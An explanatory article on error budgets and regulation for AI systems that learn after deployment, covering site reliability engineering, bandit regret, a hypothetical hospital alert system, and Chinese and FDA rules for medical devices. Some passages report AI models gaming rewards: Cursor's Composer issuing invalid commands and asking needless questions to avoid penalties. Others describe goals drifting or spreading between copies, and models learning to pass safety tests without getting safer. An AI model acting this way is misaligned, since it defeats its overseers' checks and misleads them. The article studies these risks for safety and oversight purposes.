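# Acceptable error budgets for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

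## What an error budget is and why a learning system uses it up

Developers train and test most AI systems before release, then deploy a fixed version. Other systems keep learning while people depend on them, and they will make mistakes that a fixed system would not, either because they try something new or because they learn the wrong lesson from recent data. An error budget is the amount of such error or harm, measured by number and severity over a stated period, at which the learning or the use must stop.

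Anyone who sets an error budget has to specify how many errors are acceptable, how severe they may be, who decides, how to detect when the system exceeds the budget, and who is responsible for the harm. The main proposals are to freeze the system at release, have a regulator approve planned changes in advance, use statistical methods to cap the chance of a bad update, forbid irreparable errors, and expand use in stages. Much of the argument comes from medicine because it has the most developed rules.

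### Locked and adaptive systems

The usual definitions of locked and adaptive algorithms come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical software. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may produce one output in March and a different one in April. The FDA described a spectrum between the two and divided adaptation into learning, in which the algorithm derives a change from new cases, and updating, in which the changed version goes into use.

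The distinction between learning and updating matters for an error budget because a new version can't harm anyone until it is in use. In a system that learns continuously, the two happen together, and each case may change how the system handles the next. With periodic updates, the maker gathers cases for a day or a month, trains a new version and swaps it in, and the model is locked between swaps. This gives the maker an obvious time to test, but any fault the test misses remains until someone replaces that version.

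An update can change something other than the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a 2026 overview of more than twenty start-ups in the field, also counts stored memories and revised instructions as updates if they last and change what the system does next time. A customer-service agent that writes itself a note on how to handle refunds has therefore been updated, even though its model's weights stay the same. Gradient Flow rates changes to memory and instructions as cheaper and easier to reverse than changes to weights, and expects weight updates to become routine first in high-volume work with clear feedback.

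Drift is one reason to let a system keep learning. Patients, diseases and methods of recording data change, and a locked model, which does not change with them, can become less accurate, as the FDA notes in its glossary of AI terms. Yet testers and regulators still treat adaptive models as a special case. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the international forum of medical device regulators, warns that adaptive models may need considerations beyond those it covers. Similarly, the 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* notes that many alignment methods assume a single static model.

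### A system retrained from live use

Cursor, a company that sells an AI-assisted code editor, already retrains models from live use, at low stakes. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. Cursor trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* using a simplified version, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore scores better on average than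 showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor penalizes an unwanted suggestion a third as much as it rewards a welcome one. It could choose that ratio freely because a rejected suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment.

The training method needs data from the version it is adjusting, so the company has to release each new version to users to learn from it. In 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step, on traffic of more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers mostly lost suggestions they did not want.

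In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported new versions as often as every five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The new version may be worse than the old one in unexpected ways, so the company tests it before release. In trials comparing versions on live users, Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

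The same post describes two faults the model picked up through this training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its score. Left unchecked, this would have sharply reduced how often it made edits, but Cursor saw the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. A locked model would not have acquired either fault in use. The faults led to some invalid commands and needless questions, and nobody had to ask whether these were acceptable.

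### Where the term comes from

"Error budget" is a term from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping large online services running. Google's *Introduction* to the subject starts with a conflict between developers, who want to release new features, and operators, who want nothing to break. Both goals are reasonable, but they conflict because roughly 70% of outages at the company follow from changes to a live system. Google's solution is to set a reliability target below 100% and treat the difference as an amount of failure the service can use up. A service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests has an error budget of 0.1% of requests.

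*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an imaginary online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. Releases go ahead unless failures exceed that number, in which case the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget and fix its root cause. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, error budgets lead developers to police themselves. They take chances when plenty of budget is left and ask for more testing when it runs low, because an overrun would stall their own launch.

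An error budget suits a learning system well in one respect, because the budget exists to allow changes to a live system and every update is such a change.

The rest of the idea transfers badly to systems whose errors injure people, a limit Google's engineers recognized themselves. They held that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. They tolerated failure because users cannot tell 99.999% availability from 100% when their own laptops, Wi-Fi and power supplies fail so often. That reasoning does not apply to a patient whose stroke goes unnoticed. Other failures do not hide the injury, the patient cannot try again as a user can reload a page, and the harm remains when the budget resets each quarter.

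It also matters who bears the losses from errors. Google treats the target as a business question that depends on what users will be happy with and what alternatives they have. Where a failed request only loses revenue, the value of greater reliability can be calculated: for a service that earns $1 million, Google values an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% at $900, so it is worth making only if it costs less. The same calculation for injuries would require putting a monetary value on them, and a patient in a hospital bed cannot switch to a rival's software. Medical errors are also harder to count, because a missed diagnosis may come to light months later or never, whereas a monitoring system registers a failed request at once. The rule can still take the same form. People agree on a limit before anything has gone wrong, and exceeding it stops further changes without a fresh argument.

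### Rate, count and the chance of even one

A reliability target is a rate, but an error budget can also limit other quantities. If a system makes *N* decisions, each with an independent chance *p* of an error, the budget can cap the average error rate, *p*; the total number of errors, which will be about *Np*; or the probability of at least one error, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

A low error rate can still leave a high probability that the error happens at least once. If an error has a one-in-a-million chance per decision, its rate is only 0.0001%, but over a million decisions the expected count is one and the probability of at least one such error is about 63%. This matters little if the error is a misplaced code suggestion. If the error is irreparable, meaning that no later good performance can undo the harm, the system is more likely than not to cause that harm. Reducing the probability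 to 1% over the same million decisions would require lowering the chance per decision to about one in a hundred million.

The choice also determines how strict the budget becomes as a system spreads. A rate limit permits twice as many injuries when there are twice as many patients. A fixed count stays the same, so it becomes stricter with each hospital that joins. A cap on the probability of even one error also becomes stricter as hospitals join, and is usually far more demanding than a fixed count.

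Errors also differ in severity. In Google's example of an application that stores contacts, one fault intermittently stops profile pictures from loading, while another shows one user's private contacts to someone else. Both could produce the same number of errors, but engineers would take the whole service down while they repaired the leak. A budget can account for severity by counting a grave error as, say, a thousand trivial ones, but then a maker who eliminates a thousand trivial errors has made room for a grave one. Separate limits for each class of harm prevent that exchange, but people may prefer weights because separate limits require somebody to write down an acceptable number of deaths.

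### Why learning costs errors

A locked system can meet any of these limits by being good enough at release, at least until conditions change. A learning system also makes some errors in order to learn. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) presents it as a framework for making decisions over time under uncertainty. On each round the learner picks one option and sees only what that option yields. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the resulting tension between exploitation, staying with whatever has worked best so far, and exploration, trying something that might work better. Clinical trials are a standard application, in which some patients receive the worse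 treatment so that doctors can find out which one it is.

Suppose treatment A succeeds in 90% of cases and treatment B in 80%, but the learner does not know this. It tries each on 500 patients, then uses the better one. The 500 patients who received B had about 50 more failures than they would have had under A, and those extra failures came from finding out which treatment was better. If B had succeeded in 89% of cases, each trial of it would have added a tenth as many failures on average. But the learner would have needed about a hundred times as many trials to tell the two apart, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the total would have been about 500 extra failures. Detecting a smaller difference therefore adds fewer failures per patient but more overall.

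Instead of trying an option, a learner can infer its outcome from similar cases, old records or a simulation, or ask someone who knows. Each of these works only as far as the new case resembles what the learner or its adviser already understands. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without such help, an untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster", and the learner cannot predict which.

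Many deployed systems never explore deliberately. For example, a diagnostic model's maker may retrain it on last month's confirmed cases without experimenting on patients. The model can still get worse if those cases were few or mislabelled, or if training on them made it fail on cases it used to get right. Errors from a bad update count against the same budget as errors from exploration.

### Regret

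Learning theorists measure the cost of learning as regret: the gap between what a learner achieved while it was learning and what a reference policy would have achieved in the same situations. In the bandit problem the reference is the single best option, played every time. With *K* options, *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) gives the standard formula, which in slightly altered notation reads

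$$R_T = \mu^* T - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mu_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, μ\* the average payoff of the best option, μ_i the average payoff of option *i*, and N_i(T) the number of times the learner chose it. For the two treatments above, the best policy would have had 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 successes in the trial period. The learner had 450 + 400 = 850, so its regret is 50. The best treatment would also have failed in 100 of the 1,000 cases, but regret excludes those failures because learning did not cause them.

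A learner has sublinear regret if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero. Theorists usually count this as success. Regret often grows like the square root of *T*. Even a crude method can achieve sublinear regret. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook by Hazan, describes one that picks at random in a small share of rounds, losing up to a full unit in each, and otherwise plays what it has learned.

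| Decisions (T) | Total regret, if equal to √T | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The right-hand column shows the theoretical guarantee, which improves tenfold from row to row while the middle column worsens by the same factor. If each unit of regret is one extra error, a learner that has made a million decisions has made 1,000 extra errors, even though its excess error rate is only 0.1%. Those 1,000 errors would use up the entire allowance of Thurgood's online game, leaving none for other faults.

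Better algorithms accumulate regret more slowly. One called UCB1 adds a bonus to each option's average result so far, equal to √(2 ln *n* / *n_i*), where *n* counts all rounds and *n_i* the rounds spent on that option, and then picks the option with the highest sum. After a million rounds, an option tried 100 times has a bonus of about 0.53 and one tried 10,000 times a bonus of about 0.05, so the algorithm keeps returning to the options it has tried least, though less and less often. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is close to the best possible, because Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret in this setting must grow at least logarithmically. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) uses that bound as the test of whether an algorithm has solved the problem. Since a logarithm grows very slowly but without limit, a learner of this kind will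 eventually exceed any fixed lifetime count of errors, although it may stay within a yearly one.

Regret also adds up errors as if they were interchangeable, so it is a poor measure when a single error can be irreparable. Plaut and colleagues point out that aiming for sublinear regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe cannot happen.

### A hospital example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an alert system to detect a dangerous condition. The hospital sees 100,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have the condition. The system catches 90% of them and misses 100. Its maker updates it every week, and the hospital's error budget allows those updates to cause up to 10 extra misses a year.

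The budget of 10 extra missed cases a year equals a drop of one percentage point in sensitivity, the share of true cases the system catches. If updates lowered sensitivity from 90% to 89% and it stayed there all year, the system would use up the budget. Each week, about 19 patients with the condition arrive and the system misses about two of them. An update that cut sensitivity to 80% would add roughly two more misses a week, and if later updates kept the fault, the budget would run out in the sixth week.

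The harm an error budget allows also depends on how severe the errors are. If one extra miss in ten leads to a death, using the whole budget means one expected death and about a 65% chance of at least one. A hospital that thought it had accepted only 10 late diagnoses has also accepted that risk. And because the budget counts only misses, an update that raised the alarm for every patient would stay within it while producing 99,000 false alarms, so the hospital needs a second limit for false alarms.

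"Extra" here means compared with the version in use before the updates began, applied to the same patients. Over a year, the updated system might catch 30 patients whom the old version would have missed, and miss 10 whom the old version would have caught. Measured as regret, this is a net gain of 20, even though 10 people came to harm because the system was learning. The hospital has used none of its error budget if it lets gains offset losses, but all of it if it counts each person made worse off. To find out which patients fall into either group, it would have to keep the old version running alongside the new one.

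## The case for freezing a system once it is in use

The hospital could avoid using any of its error budget by allowing no learning in use. The maker would train, test and lock the model before shipping it, and would put any later version through the same tests before it reached a patient. Most medical AI and the large general-purpose models work this way today. According to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as of December 2025.

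The case for freezing depends on what anyone can know about a system at the moment it acts. It is strongest for properties that take weeks to test and that users would not notice or report. Someone can accept it without thinking that live learning usually makes systems worse, and Cursor's models did improve on average.

### What a test result is evidence of

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the argument using the example of a government safety institute. The institute tests a model, M, and writes a report before the developer deploys it. The report is useful because people use the same M that the institute tested. If M learns from its users, they are soon using a different model, M′. The report applies to M′ only if nothing M has learned since the test affects the property in question, and the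 institute has no evidence that this is so.

The Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. CodeBot passes its tests: it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users are security researchers, and it learns from them how exploits work. Others object when it refuses a request, and most turn out to have a legitimate reason for asking, so it learns to give way. Six months later, the report is wrong about what CodeBot can do and what it will refuse, although nobody attacked the system.

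CodeBot is hypothetical, but fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new data, has produced similar side effects. Stephanie Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style. These cases show that training can change behaviour nobody meant to change, but not how often live learning would do so. In each case, the developer also had a fixed version to examine afterwards.

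Chan argues that both current evaluations and the reinforcement learning developers use to instil good behaviour are too expensive to run continually on a system that keeps learning. Cursor's fastest schedule for Composer, a new version every five hours, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. An evaluation lasting two weeks would cover one version in 67, and that version would be long out of use by the time the results arrived.

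Chan and the Oxford Initiative also worry that a system that learns from all its inputs will learn from its tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off, but the testing would still cost money and cause delays.

Laws that depend on a model's properties at release have the same weakness. Wilf-Townsend points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out some models by the computing power used to train them, which stands in for what they can do. A model that gains abilities in use could become more capable than that measure indicates. An audit before release might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but a university laboratory might later teach it more unintentionally. If each user's copy learns separately, there are at least as many models to regulate as users.

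Freezing the weights is not enough to keep a test result valid, though. The system people use also includes hidden instructions, filters and rules that route requests between models, and the provider can change any of these. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system users were getting. Anyone who relies on the fixed-object argument therefore has to freeze the whole system, or at least publish what changes and when.

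### How a system's goals might change

CodeBot could learn the wrong facts or habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways an AI agent's goals could change after release.

One reason to freeze a system is that the developer loses control over what training teaches an agent once it learns in use. Before release, a company can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed agent learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this with how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and those who sell for a living often get better at manipulating others. An agent that learned from sales results might change in a similar way.

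Another route is value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up a utilitarian has done this. An agent might start doing it because its instructions conflict, or because it meets a situation where human preferences are unclear. If the agent keeps learning, its conclusion can last and affect everything it does afterwards, whereas a system without memory loses the conclusion when the conversation ends.

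The remaining route is memetic spread, in which goals pass between copies of a model through shared memories or shared weight updates. A copy with the goal of gaining long-term influence would have a reason to pass that goal on, so such goals might spread more readily than others. The routes can also combine. For example, one agent might pick up a bad goal while working, generalise it by reflection and write it into a memory that thousands of copies read.

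These are forecasts, and the evidence for them is thin. According to the post, all these risks are much worse if people can't read the updates and the updates can move the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. The post says companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public. It suggests that a company might instead keep the learning agent in-house and release snapshots as often as it can test them thoroughly. The public would then get a series of frozen models, and the risks of live learning would fall mainly inside the company.

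The same post gives a reason not to freeze a system. If an agent misbehaves in a situation its developer did not foresee, live learning might correct it quickly, whereas a frozen agent would repeat the mistake until the next release. It's unclear whether methods that teach an agent new skills this way would be as good at correcting its values.

### Testing where a system could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that today's tests fail for learning systems, but they want to change the tests. They describe a system by an internal state *z*, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. The system answers an input *x* by drawing from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* never changes, so one round of testing describes what every user will get. In a learning system *z* changes with each interaction, and copies that serve different users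 come to behave differently. They would therefore evaluate the path of the system's behaviour over time, which they call its trajectory.

One proposal is to run copies of the system through long simulated histories before release, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. Evaluators would pause the learning at intervals and test what each copy can do and tends to do. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how easily. Evaluators could also use them to train a monitor that forecasts, from a deployed system's current state and what it is about to encounter, whether it is heading towards bad behaviour.

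Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why this might fail. The system might be chaotic, so that tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour and forecasts soon become worthless, as they do for weather. Or it might have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might find only the harmless ones. No number of good histories can rule out either problem, though a single bad one is enough to reveal it. The researchers think developers could design systems that avoid these difficulties, for example by stopping a system from learning further than the monitor can reliably predict, but they say only experiments will show whether this works.

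Chan suggests more modest measures, such as classifiers that check a system's outputs or internal activity while it runs, and tests of whether it behaves consistently where it should. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic law in the same way by day and by night, even after the law changes. She adds that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough. The Oxford Initiative also proposes a limit on how far a deployed model may move from its tested state, with automatic re-testing if it passes that limit. This resembles an error budget, but it measures how much the model has changed instead of how much harm it does, and a small change in the weights can matter more than a large one.

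Developers have no established way to show that a general-purpose model will stay safe if it keeps learning after deployment, which is a good reason to freeze it for now. That reason is weaker for a narrow device such as the hospital's alert system, because it does one job and its maker can rerun the full test after every change.

### China's rule

China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), requires a device's algorithm to stay locked while the device is in use, as Liu and Yu (2026) explain in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *Healthcare AI 2025* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a guide by lawyers practising in China, adds that a maker may build in the ability to learn, but must keep it disabled or use it only for research unless the regulator approves it separately.

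Makers can still replace one locked version with another, and the NMPA sorts these updates into major and minor. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major and needs a new review. If the maker has only added training data, the update is major when performance differs statistically significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise it is minor, and the maker handles it under its own quality system. This test already appears in the regulator's 2019 review points for deep-learning software that supports clinical decisions, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*. The review points also require makers to validate every update, including minor ones.

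Because the comparison is with the last registered version, a maker can't let performance slip a little with each minor update by comparing each version only with the one before. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. Suppose the maker of the hospital's alert system tests an update on 200 patients who have the condition. The registered version catches 180 of them, or 90%. The new version catches four that the old one missed and misses ten that the old one caught, so it catches 174, or 87%. By a standard test for paired results, if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the update would count as minor by that test alone. Yet if the drop were real, the system would miss 30 more cases a year at the hospital.

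A clear improvement also counts as a significant difference, so it triggers a review. In June 2025 the regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (2025), announced that it would simplify registration for changes that improve performance and leave the core algorithm unchanged. The details may change, because its review centre also plans to revise the AI device guideline, according to Cisema's *CMDE Unveils 2026–2027 Roadmap for Medical Device Registration Guidelines* (2026).

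Devices elsewhere are generally locked too. The FDA said in its 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had cleared had typically been locked before marketing. Liu and Yu contrast the Chinese rule with the American one, which lets a maker get approval for a plan of future changes.

### Locked models also get worse

Three studies show how drift can affect a locked model.

Surgeons used a formula called EuroSCORE to estimate a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey et al., 2013) compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients were getting older, which raised their scores, but surgery was getting safer, which a fixed formula could not take into account.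 EuroSCORE overstated the risk by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the period and 2.7 by the end, though it still separated high-risk from low-risk patients well.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They trained seven kinds of model on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then froze them and checked their predictions against the next nine years of admissions. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but increasingly overpredicted kidney injury. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the machine-learning ones.

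Change can also be sudden. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model. When the pandemic arrived, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were often sicker.

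These studies involve older and simpler models than those now on sale, and Davis and colleagues' models were not used to guide anyone's care. None of the three measured a fall in the share of true cases detected. They mostly found exaggerated risk, which in an alert system would cause false alarms more than misses. They are good evidence that a locked model can become inaccurate, but the hospital can't tell from them how fast its own system will decline or in which direction.

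Suppose, though, that drift lowers the hospital's detection rate from 90% to 87%. Over a year the system misses 130 of the 1,000 patients with the condition instead of 100. Those 30 extra misses are three times what the hospital would tolerate from learning, but none would count against its error budget, which covers only misses caused by updates. Setting that budget to zero therefore doesn't limit the harm from leaving the system unchanged. The hospital would need a separate limit on total misses.

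### Retraining offline, and what the delay costs

Supporters of freezing can reply that the maker could retrain the model offline, then test and release a new locked version, so the hospital does not have to choose between live learning and an ageing model. Patients would still be exposed to the old model's errors until the new version is released.

To estimate the extra misses, suppose detection falls steadily by three percentage points a year, and retraining restores it to 90% for patients like those in the newest data. Let *L* be the number of years from the end of data collection to release, and *G* the number of years between releases. Each version is *L* years out of date at release and *L* + *G* years out of date when the next version replaces it. The average is *L* + *G*/2 years, so the hospital has about 30 × (*L* + *G*/2) extra misses a year.

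| Gap between releases | Time from last data to release | Extra misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 30 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 15 |
| 3 months | 1 month | about 6 |

To keep these misses to 10 a year, the maker would have to cut *L* + *G*/2 to four months. That may be hard, because *L* includes the wait for confirmed diagnoses as well as the time for training, testing and any review. Rushing the tests shortens the delay but makes a bad release more likely, and each extra release adds to that risk. If drift were slower and detection fell by half a point a year, even the slowest schedule in the table would add only five misses.

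Retraining can't keep up with a sudden change like the COVID-19 pandemic, but a hospital can still switch the system off. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021). A system that learned continuously might have adapted, or it might have learned from a few chaotic weeks of data and made new errors.

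### Whether memory already breaks the freeze

Many chat assistants keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next while their weights stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count this as continual learning, because the model only looks up stored information. Someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

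Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning after deployment: within a single conversation, through stored information that lasts between conversations, and through changes to the system's parameters. All three alter how the system responds to the same input. The researchers note that even within one long conversation, current models can lose accuracy, and users can more easily get them to break their safety rules.

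The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the two groups address different questions. The Oxford distinction is right about repair, but the fixed-object argument is about whether the system in use is the one that was tested. An assistant with six months of notes is not the one its developer tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that evaluators would struggle to fake such notes before release, since real ones record long chains of events that depend on one another. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it has learned without access to its weights.

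If lasting changes to memory and instructions count as updates, these assistants are already adaptive. A strict freeze would erase their memory after every session, removing a feature that people use. A looser freeze could let them keep notes that people can read, limit how much they store, and make it easy to restore the tested state.

The hospital's alert system needs no memory of earlier patients, so a strict freeze has few drawbacks other than the harm from drift. But its maker has to check whether the system contains a general-purpose model that someone else can change. IMDRF lists loss of performance from such changes among the risks of AI devices. If the system contains such a model, the maker has to freeze the model too, or get the supplier to keep the tested version available.

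## The case for approving changes in advance, as with medical devices

A maker that retrains a locked model offline may still have to wait for a regulator to review the new version. If the hospital's detection rate drifts down by three percentage points a year, a four-month review adds about 10 missed cases a year, the same number that its error budget allows updates to cause. A regulator could remove most of this delay by reviewing planned changes once, when it reviews the device.

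Before an update is trained, the regulator can examine what the maker intends to change, how the maker will test the result, and which results would stop a release. If it approves the plan, it accepts some risk that a harmful update will pass. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and the test passes one harmful update in twenty. The maker will then release a harmful update about once in every 200 it tries. A regulator who finds that rate acceptable doesn't need to review each update, as long as the maker follows the procedure.

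### From a discussion paper to a statute

American device law assumes that a device will stay largely unchanged after the FDA evaluates it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A significant change normally requires another application. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as an alternative for software that learns. In its first application to sell a device, the maker would describe the changes it intended to make and how it would make them.

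In December 2022 Congress gave advance approval of changes a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it describes without the new application they would otherwise need. The FDA may attach conditions, including performance requirements and a duty to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Section 515C covers every type of device, and a plan is "fully optional", as an FDA official explained in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

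The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. In August 2025, the FDA replaced it with a version that has the same title and three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

Other regulators may follow. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which covers software generally, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The FDA also plans to finalise its broader January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and to draft advice on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots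 next year*.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker plans. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These may include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or improving performance for a group of patients who were underrepresented in the original data. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every customer will get the same version.

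The second part, the modification protocol, covers four matters:

- how the maker will collect data and keep test cases away from the people developing the model
- what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift, and which parts of the model may change
- how the maker will test the new version, and which results it must achieve
- how the maker will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

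The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails the criteria, the maker must record the failure and not release it. But if the maker investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it may run the test again.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests address those risks. The maker also considers how one change might affect another and what all the changes would do together.

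One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the hospital's alert system. An intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must have significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If it meets both conditions, the maker can release it, update the labelling and tell users, without a new application.

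### Automatic updates

A plan can include changes that software installs automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency promises only to consider such plans. It notes that they add complexity, suggests that makers limit what automatic updates may do, and advises makers to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorised plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

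To update itself under a plan, a device would need software that carries out the whole protocol. The software would have to gather confirmed cases, set some aside for testing, compare the new version with two earlier ones, and reject it if it failed. A manufacturer could automate this for a weekly update, but hardly for a model that changes after every patient, because there would be no time to run the tests between updates.

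The FDA also allows local updates, which adapt a device to one hospital or even one patient. These could correct a model that works badly at one site, but each site's version then has to be tested separately. The hospital in the example sees about 19 patients a week with the condition, far too few to test a weekly update. The maker would have to use old cases or cases from other hospitals, which may not reflect the local conditions that prompted the change.

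Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still locked when the FDA issued its guidance in December 2024. The plans may eventually permit devices that learn on their own, but so far they are mainly a faster way to replace one locked version with another.

### What still needs a new application

A maker needs to apply again to change the device's intended use, and usually to change the patients or conditions for which the device is indicated. It generally also needs to apply again to change the plan itself, and probably to make a planned change in a way the plan doesn't list. In one FDA example, a maker follows its plan for retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers for its test cases. Because that method departs from the protocol, the maker needs to submit a new application.

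An improvement can also fall outside the plan. In another version of the intensive-care example, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The maker must apply for approval before selling the device for that purpose, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The restriction is sensible because doctors may act differently on a forecast than on an alarm. But it also makes a plan a poor fit for a system valued mainly because it might learn something unexpected.

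If a manufacturer departed from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines and allows the agency to seek a seizure or an injunction.

### How a maker decides that a risk is acceptable

The FDA expects device makers to develop their plans within their existing risk management. For most, that means following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. The standard describes a process but does not set an acceptable level of risk.

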